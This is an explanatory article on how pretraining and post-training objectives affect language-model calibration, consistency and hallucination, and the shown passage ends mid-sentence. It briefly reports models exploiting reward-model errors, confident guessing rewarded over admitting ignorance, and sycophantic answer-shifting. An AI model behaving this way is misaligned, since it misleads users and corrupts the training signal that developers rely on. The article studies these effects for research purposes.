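# Training objectives beyond next-token prediction: calibration, consistency and causal reasoning in language models

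## What next-token prediction rewards and what later training changes

A language model is a neural network that, given some text, assigns a probability to every token (piece of text) that could come next. Developers train one in two broad phases. In pretraining, they adjust the network to give high probability to each next token in an enormous corpus, an objective called next-token prediction. In post-training, which covers everything afterwards, they adjust it to follow instructions, answer questions and solve problems. The objective in each phase is a formula, and training adjusts the network to raise or lower its value.

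Critics of next-token prediction argue that it produces fluent models that are poorly calibrated (their probabilities don't match how often their answers are right), give contradictory answers and confuse correlation with causation. Several research groups have therefore proposed objectives that train calibration, consistency and causal reasoning directly. The need for these objectives depends partly on what existing ones already reward.

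### Tokens and the cross-entropy loss

Models handle text in tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The larger models in the open family described in *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. A token of the Qwen2.5 model covers about 4.7 characters of English, according to *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026).

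In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of a model that receives the words "So long and thanks for". With the vocabulary cut down to four words, it assigns probabilities of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, a program picks one of these words at random in proportion to its probability, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

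Multiplying such probabilities gives the probability of a whole text. This is the chain rule:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The chain rule of probability is an exact identity, so a model that gets every next-token probability right also gets the probability of every long text right. Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025), in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, repeat an argument that the rule can break down because the most likely next token may not begin the most likely whole text. That can happen, but the fault lies in always picking the most likely token, not in the probabilities. Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and ten equally likely continuations, while token B has probability 0.4 and only one. Each text that begins with A then has probability 0.06, so the most likely text begins with B.

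The training loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model, here $q$, gave to the token that actually came next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log q(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

This is the cross-entropy loss. With natural logarithms, the loss for the model above would be 0.82 if the next word were "all" and 2.53 if it were "that". At each position the model receives the true preceding text rather than its own guesses, which is called teacher forcing.

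### The ideal solution

Let $p$ be the distribution from which the next token really comes, given the text so far. The expected loss then splits in two:

$$\sum_w p(w)\log\frac{1}{q(w)} = \sum_w p(w)\log\frac{1}{p(w)} + \sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

The split can be checked by adding the two logarithms on the right, which cancels $p(w)$. The sum that contains only $p$ is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor. The other sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between text and model, which is never negative and is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. Training can reduce only the divergence, so the ideal solution is the true distribution of the training text. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) states this result as a proposition. After "The food was", an ideal model gives "delicious", "expensive"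 and "bland" probabilities that match how often each comes next in the corpus, whether or not the resulting statements are true.

The loss alone is not enough to determine how far a model is from this ideal. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that separating the excess loss from the entropy requires knowing how unpredictable human text is. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) estimates that entropy as about 0.71 bits per byte, the lowest loss of any model in its comparison. This is an upper bound, since even the best model may fall short of the ideal. At 4.7 characters per token, it is a little over three bits per token, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely options. The two figures come from different texts, so this conversion is good only for the order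 of magnitude.

### Proper scoring rules

Statisticians knew the same result from weather forecasting. In 1950 Glenn Brier looked for a way to score probability forecasts that a dishonest forecaster could not game. The general definition, which Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, put in terms of rewards, also works with penalties, the convention that Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, adopt. A scoring rule $S(q, y)$ takes a forecast $q$ and an outcome $y$ and returns a penalty. It is proper if, whenever outcomes follow a distribution $p$,

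$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\,[S(p, y)] \le \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\,[S(q, y)] \quad \text{for every } q,$$

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $q = p$. Under a strictly proper rule, then, reporting one's true probability is the only best policy. For an event that either happens ($y = 1$) or does not ($y = 0$), the two best-known strictly proper rules are

$$S_{\log}(q, y) = -y\log q - (1-y)\log(1-q), \qquad S_{\text{Brier}}(q, y) = (q - y)^2.$$

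Suppose that only two tokens can follow some text and that one of them has a true probability of 0.7. If the model assigns it 0.7, the expected log loss is $-0.7\ln 0.7 - 0.3\ln 0.3$, or about 0.611, which is the entropy. If the model assigns it 0.9, the expected loss rises to about 0.765, and the extra 0.154 is the divergence. Overconfidence lowers the loss a little when the likely token appears. But when the other one appears, the loss is 2.30 instead of 1.20, and this happens often enough to outweigh the reduction. The expected Brier score also rises, from 0.21 to 0.25.

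Next-token prediction uses the logarithmic score for a practical reason. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that it is the only proper scoring rule, up to rescaling, that depends solely on the probability given to what occurred. A Brier score for a whole text would also require the probability of every other possible text, and the K2-Horizon vocabulary allows about 63 billion continuations of just two tokens. Shao and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the Brier score to each token separately.

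Under a proper scoring rule, the true distribution gets the best expected score. A finite network trained on finite text may not reach that optimum, so how close real models come has to be measured. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently.

### The stages of training

Pretraining uses most of the data and computing time. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, followed by a "mid-training" stage of about 1.9 trillion more carefully chosen tokens under the same objective. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar sequence for the Allen Institute for AI's open models: up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of mid-training, and another 50 or 100 billion to train the model to handle long documents. For the 32-billion-parameter model, these stages took about 47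 days, compared with about nine for post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) and most of the literature call the resulting model a base model.

Developers collect prompts with good responses and continue training the model on them, a step usually called supervised fine-tuning. The loss is still cross-entropy, so the logarithmic score still applies, but it now favours the distribution of the chosen answers. If the people or models that wrote those answers always sounded certain, a model that imitates them perfectly will also always sound certain.

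**Reinforcement learning from preferences.** Here the formula changes. People compare pairs of answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. The language model then generates answers of its own, and training raises their expected score. As *Controllable AI* (2026) emphasises, there is no longer a fixed target text to predict. Maximising the learned score alone would invite the model to exploit the reward model's errors, so, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, often the one that imitation produced:

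$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x, y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The best solution multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, which makes the answers people like more probable and the rest less probable. The reward does not depend on whether the model's probabilities match observed frequencies.

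**Correctness-only reward.** For mathematics, programming and other tasks with checkable answers, developers replace the reward model with a check that gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the objective has the same form as the one for preferences and differs only in where the reward $r$ comes from.

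Developers vary the order of these steps. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five specialised copies, merged their weights, and did the imitation training last.

Correctness-only reward affects probabilities quite differently from log loss. The example is again a question with two candidate answers, one of which has a 0.7 probability of being right given all the evidence the model has. The table shows the expected values of the two penalties and the reward for different probabilities of choosing that answer. Lower penalties and higher rewards are better.

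| Probability given to the likelier answer | Log loss | Brier score | Correctness-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Both penalties are lowest at 0.7. The reward keeps rising until the model gives the likelier answer every time, so *SanSi* (2026) concludes that such a reward trains the answer but not the probability. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) adds that a lucky guess receives the same reward as a well-founded answer, and that admitting ignorance receives zero reward, as a wrong answer does. A guess with a one per cent chance of success therefore has a higher expected reward than "I don't know".

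*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the difference to a logarithm. Correctness-only training maximises the probability of a right answer, averaged over questions, whereas maximum likelihood, the principle behind cross-entropy, maximises the average logarithm of that probability. The logarithm gives hard questions more weight. If the model answers a question correctly one time in ten, the gradient for that question is ten times as large as under the plain reward. The logarithm also restores the optimum at 0.7 in the example above.

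When a question has several acceptable answers, rewarding only correctness doesn't determine which of them a model should give. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, considers a base model that gives five answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, of which only the first three are right. Without a KL penalty, a model that always gives the first answer scores as well as one that varies among the three. The penalty breaks this tie. At $\beta = 0.5$ the share of right answers rises from 0.50 to about 0.88, and as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero the ideal solution gives the three right answers probabilities approaching 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, the same proportions as in the base model. Dymetman argues that real networks cannot represent this solution exactly, and that a small $\beta$ then pushes them towards a few of the right answers. Some developers omit the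 penalty, as Damani and colleagues did in their experiments.

### Targets, charges and the main reply

Every formula so far scores one answer at a time. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this misses properties that exist only across multiple answers. If a model answers "yes" to both "Is the Nile longer than the Amazon?" and "Is the Amazon longer than the Nile?", at least one of those answers must be wrong, and we can tell without knowing either river's length. They propose scoring sets of answers together, using what they call a consistency function.

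Predicting the effects of interventions, where someone sets a variable from outside, is another distinct target. A falling barometer is good evidence of a coming storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause one. The probability of a storm given a low reading is therefore different from its probability given that someone forced the reading low. Cross-entropy measures only how well a model predicts text from earlier text. A model may learn a good deal about interventions from accounts of experiments in the corpus, but the loss doesn't directly measure whether it can predict an action's effects.

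Critics charge language models with miscalibration, inconsistency and causal confusion. Miscalibrated models express high confidence in answers that are often wrong. Inconsistent models give answers to related questions that cannot all be true, or change their answers with the opinion the user seems to hold. Causally confused models use correlations in text to predict what would happen if someone acted.

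Wyatt and colleagues trace many weaknesses of language models to next-token prediction itself, including the accumulation of small errors over a long output and the shortcuts that teacher forcing can encourage. The main reply is that the objective is sound and the faults come from later training or the data. The mathematics above supports this reply on calibration, and Damani and colleagues cite studies in which initially well-calibrated models became overconfident after reinforcement learning. The reply is weaker on consistency. Pres and colleagues do link sycophancy, the habit of shifting answers towards what the user seems to believe, to training on human preferences. They also accept that consistency can emerge from scoring answers singly if the process behind the data is regular, the model is expressive enough and the data has sufficient coverage, but they doubt that the coverage is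 sufficient. When the writers in a corpus contradict one another, the objective does not push even an ideal predictor to settle on one view. Blaming the data for weaknesses in causal reasoning partly concedes the criticism, because an objective that only matches text cannot supply what the text leaves out.

Comparing a base model with the same model after post-training does not cleanly isolate what post-training changes, because recent base models have already been trained on much of what post-training used to introduce. About 10 trillion tokens of the K2-Horizon pretraining corpus are synthetic, and Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in mid-training.

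## Whether predicting text well makes a model calibrated

A real network may fall short of the ideal predictor in ways that make its probabilities a poor guide to whether an answer is right. Testing for this requires a measure of calibration and a decision about which of the model's several probabilities to measure.

### ECE and AUROC

A model is calibrated if, of the answers it gives with confidence $c$, a share $c$ are right, whatever the value of $c$. Few answers have exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into bins of similar confidence and average the gaps. This is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

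$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and acc and conf are that bin's accuracy and average confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) uses ten bins of equal width.

Suppose a model answers twenty questions, ten at 90% confidence and ten at 60%. It gets seven of the first ten right and six of the second ten. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and zero. Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.10.

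Now suppose another model gets the same thirteen questions right but gives every answer a confidence of 65%. All twenty answers fall into one bin, confidence equals accuracy, and the ECE is zero. But these confidences are useless for deciding which answers to check, because they are all the same. This shows up in the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Here every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance. The overconfident model's AUROC is about 0.55, slightly better than chance.

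The Brier score penalises both faults. It is 0.245 for the overconfident model and 0.228 for the constant one. If the overconfident model lowered its 90% answers to 70%, its score would fall to 0.225, the best of the three. Optimising ECE alone is risky for the same reason. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports on a model trained only on calibration error. Its calibration error fell almost to zero, but its accuracy fell to 25%, the level of random guessing.

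### Four different things to calibrate

In a multiple-choice question, the whole answer is a single token (A, B, C or D), so the probability the model gives that token is also its confidence in the answer. Confidence is harder to measure on open questions, because the same answer can be worded in different ways. Asked for the capital of France, a model might produce "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The probability of each string depends on its wording as well as on the answer, so the model's confidence in Paris is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that mean Paris.

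A model can also state its confidence as a percentage, but that percentage is generated text and need not agree with the probabilities that produced the answer. A long story or encyclopedia article may have no right answer, but we can still check whether the model's output has about the same entropy, or unpredictability, as human writing.

These quantities differ in practice. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes models prompted with a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7. The models can repeat the figure, but the probabilities from which they sample flips don't match it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. For the base version of Qwen3 4B, the ECE was 0.04 when the researchers read confidence from the answer tokens and 0.45 when they asked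 the model for a percentage. Asking for a percentage gave a worse ECE for all six models. So the common claim that base models are well calibrated is true of only some of their probabilities.

The claim that predicting text well makes a model calibrated began with results on multiple-choice questions. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found larger models well calibrated on varied multiple-choice and true/false questions, though replacing one option with "none of the above" harmed both accuracy and calibration. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) plotted one model's calibration before and after post-training, and it was clearly worse afterward. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still relies on that report for the same point. Neither result settles whether a model trained on tokens should assign sensible probabilities to meanings.

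### Why pretraining might calibrate meanings

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that predicting text well should make a model calibrated, under conditions they specify. Only some steps in their argument have proofs.

A function $B$ sorts answers by meaning. The researchers sample 50 answers to a question without altering the model's probabilities, and apply $B$ to each. If 35 mean Paris, ten mean Rome and five mean Berlin, the model's semantic confidence is 0.7, the share of the largest group. The model counts as right if the largest group matches the reference answer. It is semantically calibrated if it is right on 70% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 0.7, and likewise at every other confidence level.

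Suppose instead that on those questions the largest group is right only 60% of the time. There is then a simple way to lower the log loss. Multiply the probability of every string in the largest group by a factor $e^{\tau}$ and rescale so that the total is one. With $c$ for confidence and $a$ for accuracy, the average loss changes by

$$\Delta(\tau) = -\tau a + \log\big(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}\big).$$

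At $\tau = 0$ the slope of this curve is $c - a$. If confidence equals accuracy, the slope is zero and, because the curve is convex, no reweighting of this kind can lower the loss. If they differ, some reweighting does lower it. A model is therefore calibrated exactly when no such reweighting lowers its loss, a condition Nakkiran and colleagues call local loss optimality. They prove this equivalence for any way of grouping answers and any set of questions, and also prove that a model is nearly calibrated exactly when it is nearly locally loss-optimal.

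Nakkiran and colleagues then assume that if a simple adjustment would lower the loss, the network will already have learned it during pretraining. They take this idea from earlier work on classifiers and can support it only in part. An existing theorem shows, roughly, that minimising the loss over a family of networks leaves no improvement that slightly smaller networks could represent. The way language models are usually trained also supports the assumption, because developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often keep training for accuracy while the loss gets worse, which Nakkiran and colleagues think explains why some image classifiers are badly overconfident.

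How plausible the assumption is depends on how much better calibration would reduce the loss. In the example, the best factor is about 0.64, which lowers confidence from 0.7 to 0.6 and reduces log loss by about 0.023 units per question. At roughly three bits per token of English, that is about one per cent of the loss on a single token. Halving the gap cuts the reduction to about a quarter. Pretraining therefore pushes a model towards calibration, but only weakly once the errors are small, and it would be hard to predict from the theory alone how well calibrated a given model becomes.

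Nor is the adjustment obviously easy for a language model to make. It applies to whole answers, and the model produces one token at a time. To make Paris answers less likely, it has to change the probabilities of first tokens, before any answer exists. The correct change multiplies each candidate token's probability by

$$1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\,g,$$

where $g$ is the probability that an answer continuing with that token will end up in the largest group. In the example, the token "Paris" has $g = 1$ and gets a factor of 0.64. "Rome" has $g = 0$ and keeps its weight. If 70% of the answers that begin with "It's" go on to name Paris, "It's" gets a factor of 0.75. Rescaling follows. The network thus needs some internal estimate of where its own answer is heading.

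Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, given these estimates, a small circuit added to the network can make the adjustment. They do not prove that training would find such a circuit. Their overall claim, which they label heuristic, is that a base model will be semantically calibrated wherever it can easily predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, even if it can't predict which answer is right. The claim covers only confidence in the top answer, because calibrating the probabilities of all the possible meanings together would require a family of adjustments too large to learn.

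The theory compares a model with the distribution that produced its training text, so calibration on a test also requires that distribution to match the test's questions and correct answers. If nine pages in ten repeat the same mistake about some question, the model with the lowest possible loss gives the mistake a probability of 0.9. It is then perfectly calibrated as a predictor of pages but badly wrong about the world. For this reason, Nakkiran and colleagues expect miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, which they did not include in their tests. Even for ordinary trivia and arithmetic, the training text matches the test only loosely, since nobody pretrains a model on a single test set. They assume that the corpus is broad enough to cover such questions and that the model can recognise which kind it faces.

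### Testing the theory on base models

The researchers ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Mistral, Llama and Gemma models (the paper's summary calls the last family Gemini) with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. The four datasets were GSM8K (school arithmetic), OpenMathInstruct (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA and SimpleQA (short factual questions chosen for difficulty). The models were either base or post-trained and answered in up to three styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or a chain of thought, which is written-out reasoning followed by an answer. This makes six configurations, with chain of thought tested only on mathematics. Every prompt included five worked examples in the required style.

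The theory predicts calibration in two of the six cases: base models giving short answers and base models giving one-sentence answers. In nearly all tests of these two cases, the models were well calibrated. The table shows the calibration errors of two Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct, measured with a smoothed version of ECE.

| Model | Version | Short answer | One sentence | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
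| Qwen3 8B | Base | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 |
| Qwen3 8B | Post-trained | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3 14B | Base | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 |
| Qwen3 14B | Post-trained | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

The low figures for base models are more impressive than they may look, because competition mathematics is hard to do in a single step. The models were often wrong when they had to answer immediately, but the spread of their answers reflected how likely they were to be wrong.

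The calibration errors near 0.95 need more caution. An overconfident model's calibration error cannot exceed its error rate, so these models were wrong at least 95% of the time while giving nearly the same answer every time. Nakkiran and colleagues report that Qwen models often started reasoning even when the prompt asked for a single word, and that they discarded short-style mathematics responses that ran too long. The remaining responses may not represent the models' usual behaviour. The direction of the result is believable, but much of its size may come from the answer format.

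Model size made little difference to calibration. Among base models without chain of thought, the researchers found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. Earlier multiple-choice studies had found that calibration improved with scale. The new result fits the theory, which has no term for scale. However, a model that is usually unsure and usually wrong can be calibrated without being very useful.

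A more direct test looked at the condition itself, whether a model can predict its own answers. For five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the researchers trained a small add-on (a LoRA adapter) to predict the distribution of the original model's final answers from a GSM8K question. They then compared the add-on's prediction error with the original model's calibration error in all three answer styles. The two errors rose together. The chain-of-thought cases were hard to predict and poorly calibrated, and so was the smallest model when it answered in sentences. The test has only fifteen data points, from one model family and one dataset, but it is the evidence that bears most closely on the proposed mechanism. A looser theory that base models tend to be well calibrated would not have predicted which of them fail.

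### Reasoning before answering

Chain of thought helps with hard problems because the model works out something it could not have produced immediately. This breaks the condition, because at the first token the model has no good estimate of the final answer to adjust.

Base models were underconfident when they reasoned through math problems. On GSM8K, the most common answer among the 50 samples was almost always right, but often by a modest margin. If 30 samples reach the right answer and the other 20 give various wrong ones, semantic confidence is only 0.6, even though the majority answer is correct. Across many such questions, accuracy approaches 100% while confidence stays far below it. This miscalibration is fairly harmless for someone who uses the majority answer. The low confidence is a better description of a single sampled answer, which is right less often than the majority answer.

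The direction of the calibration error can reverse. Post-trained models using chain of thought were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct problems. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) found that letting small models reason at greater length could raise their confidence faster than their accuracy. It tested them on reasoning traps, which are problems that invite a plausible wrong answer, and it presents the effect as an observation about small models, not a general law. The safest conclusion is that reasoning removes the grounds for expecting calibration. Whether a model is then overconfident or underconfident seems to depend on the model and the problem.

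### What later training does to calibration

The theory assumes training with log loss or another proper scoring rule, so it applies to imitation of chosen answers as well as pretraining. It does not apply to preference training or correctness-only reward, which use neither. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version trained to imitate good answers, and a version that then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

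*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares imitation, reinforcement learning and DPO as ways of training the same post-trained Qwen3 4B model on the same data. Imitation restored calibration that the model's earlier reinforcement learning had damaged, but the other two methods did not. Since the data were identical, this suggests that the difference came from the objective.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured how post-training changed next-token calibration on MMLU for six pairs of models. On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 0.131. ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.08 for Llama 3.1 70B, but from 0.06 to 0.38 for Gemma 3 4B. These figures come from prompts without the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into turns. Adding the template, as ordinary chat products do, raised ECE by a further 0.027.

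They traced part of the chat effect to who appeared to have given the answer. They showed each model the same answer twice, once as the model's own reply and once as the user's suggestion, and asked how likely it was to be correct. Every model was more confident when the answer appeared as its own. The average difference was 16 percentage points when they measured confidence by the probability of the word "true", and 27 points when the models chose from a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". The answer was the same in both cases, so the extra confidence cannot reflect better evidence.

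Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95. In a series of openly documented Llama 3.1 8B checkpoints, the number rose after imitation training, again after DPO, and again after training with a correctness-only reward. Two of the paper's tables disagree on whether post-training raised or lowered accuracy, so this report omits the exact counts. The rise after imitation still needs explaining, because imitation uses log loss, which is a proper scoring rule. The data probably explain it. The imitation examples in *Know When You're Wrong* covered the same tasks as the tests. A general mix of chat answers does not, so a model may learn to sound confident without learning the knowledge behind the answers. A proper scoring rule calibrates a model to its training examples, and the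 benefit carries over to other questions only if they are similar.

Post-training does not necessarily destroy the information, and one way to recover it is to use a base model. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses small base models to correct the confidence of post-trained ones without labelled answers. Using Gemma 3 12B as the guide reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 21.2% to 7.0%. Gemma is much smaller and comes from another company, so the size of this improvement suggests that base models contain similar, usable information about which questions are hard.

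### Long generated text

The good results for base models concern answers of a sentence or less. Over longer stretches, pretraining does considerably worse. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, studied whether a model's output is as unpredictable as it should be. With $q$ for the model and $p$ for human text, a model is entropy calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[-\log q(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[-\log q(y)].$$

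The left side is the entropy of the text the model generates, and the right side is the model's log loss on human text. The equation holds for an ideal predictor, because $q$ and $p$ are then the same. Text with too much entropy tends to be incoherent, and text with too little tends to be repetitive.

Cao and colleagues had base models from four families, the largest with 72 billion parameters, continue the openings of Wikipedia passages, stories and programming solutions for up to 1,024 tokens. The models' loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, but the entropy of the text they generated kept rising. Because of teacher forcing, a model's own mistakes enter its context only when it generates text. One strange token makes the next prediction less certain, which makes another strange token more likely.

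Larger models barely improved on this for prose. Cao and colleagues fitted the calibration error to a power of model size and found exponents of around −0.05 for the two text datasets and −0.3 for code. Even at an exponent of −0.10, better than the text average, cutting the error tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. They explain the difference with a simplified model in which generation goes off course whenever it produces an item that appeared only once in training. If the $i$-th most common item has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, the chance of producing such an item shrinks as $m^{1/\alpha - 1}$, where $m$ is the number of training examples. Word frequencies in prose have an $\alpha$ close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero, because more data always brings more rare items. The code dataset has an $\alpha$ of 1.5, which gives −0.33. The researchers acknowledge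 that three datasets are too few to establish the relationship, but the predicted exponents are close to the measured ones.

The same reasoning accounts for both this result and that of Nakkiran and colleagues, though the two may seem to conflict. If we raise the probability of every complete text to a power $b$ and rescale, the slope of the log loss at $b = 1$ is the loss minus the entropy. Excess entropy therefore means that the loss can be improved, just as a gap between confidence and accuracy did for short answers. This improvement is much harder to achieve, because a network predicting one token at a time would need to estimate the entropy of everything that might follow each candidate token, perhaps over a thousand tokens. A model can plausibly foresee whether it is about to answer "Paris", but it is harder to foresee how unpredictable the rest of a story will be.

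Developers have other ways to get coherent long text from these models, but they can make the models worse at predicting human text. One is to lower the sampling temperature, which favours likely tokens at each step. Cao and colleagues found that this reduced entropy but raised the loss on human text, because the model then gave too little probability to things people do write. Post-training had the same two effects, and the largest post-trained models ended up with too little entropy. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how widely story continuations spread after each stage of post-training in OLMo 2, an earlier open model family from the Allen Institute. In the 7-billion-parameter model, imitation training reduced the spread by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, imitation training reduced it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%, so neither method is consistently the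 main cause.

The trade-off can be avoided in theory. Cao and colleagues prove that if a separate model could accurately predict the entropy of the text still to come, a procedure could use its predictions to adjust each token's probability, calibrating the entropy without raising the loss on human text. They consider their procedure impractical, since it needs one predictor for every position in the text and every token in the vocabulary, with repeated sampling to train each one.

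## Why a calibrated predictor still states falsehoods

A perfectly calibrated language model would still state falsehoods. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday. If it is calibrated, it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, which is the best its evidence allows. But when it generates text, it has to pick one date, and the resulting sentence is false 364 times out of 365. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like this hallucinations.

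Kalai, Nachum and colleagues build a general argument on such cases in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They argue that pretraining leads models to produce falsehoods even when the training text contains none, and that hallucinations then persist because most tests reward guessing. Their earlier paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), gives the argument at greater length.

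### From classifying statements to generating them

The argument starts with a finite set of plausible statements, divided into valid statements $V$ and errors $E$. The training distribution $p$ contains only valid statements. This assumption makes the model's task easier, since real corpora contain mistakes that it may copy.

Now imagine a test of telling the two kinds apart. Half the test items are valid statements drawn from $p$, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. A language model $\hat p$ can take this test if we count a statement as accepted whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the share of items it misclassifies (the letters stand for "is it valid"), and let err be the probability that a statement the model generates is an error. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any model,

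$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat p(T) - p(T)|,$$

where $T$ is the set of statements that the model accepts. The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, $\delta$, is a weak measure of miscalibration: the gap between how often the model generates statements from $T$ and how often they occur in the source.

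The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. An accepted error has probability above $1/|E|$ in the model but only $1/(2|E|)$ in the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the classification error. Rejected valid statements all lie in the model's low-probability region. If $\delta$ is small, the model generates from that region about as often as the source does. The valid statements there have combined probability at most $|V|/|E|$ in the model, so nearly everything else it generates there is false.

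The unknown birthday shows how tight the bound can be. One date is valid and the other 364 are errors. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects them all. It is wrong only about the true date, which makes up half the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 1/2. No date is in $T$, so $\delta$ is zero. The bound is therefore $1 - 1/364$, or about 99.7%, almost exactly the model's actual error rate of 364/365.

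Pretraining should make $\delta$ small because, unless $\delta$ is zero, reweighting the statements in $T$ would lower the log loss. Nakkiran and colleagues gave the same reason for short answers. Kalai and colleagues support this prediction with multiple-choice results, including the GPT-4 calibration plot. The sampling experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues are more relevant to the theorem because they concern answers that a model generates, although they don't measure $\delta$ itself.

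The proof applies to any method that fits a distribution to text, whether or not the method predicts one token at a time. It therefore doesn't support the view that hallucinations come from committing to each word before planning the next.

The theorem also lets researchers use known causes of misclassification to explain why language models state falsehoods. One cause is that a model can't represent the pattern. Trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, cannot tell "She lost it and was completely out of" from the same sentence beginning with "He". If the only valid endings are "her mind" for the first and "his mind" for the second, such a model must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. Errors about birthdays have a different cause, which is that there is no pattern to learn.

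### Facts that appear only once

How often a model encounters an unknown fact, such as a person's birthday, depends on how many facts are missing from its training data. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) introduced the original form of this argument, proving that a calibrated model hallucinates on arbitrary facts at a rate close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. That version had no prompts and no option to say "I don't know". Later work added both and connected the result to classification.

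Counting the facts that appear once in the training data gives an estimate of the facts that never appear, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If we remove one statement at random from the data, the chance that its subject appears nowhere in the rest is exactly the share of statements whose subject appears once. The next statement from the same source is much like the one removed, so this share also estimates how often the source will mention something new.

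For questions with a single correct answer chosen at random, the bound that Kalai and colleagues derive is

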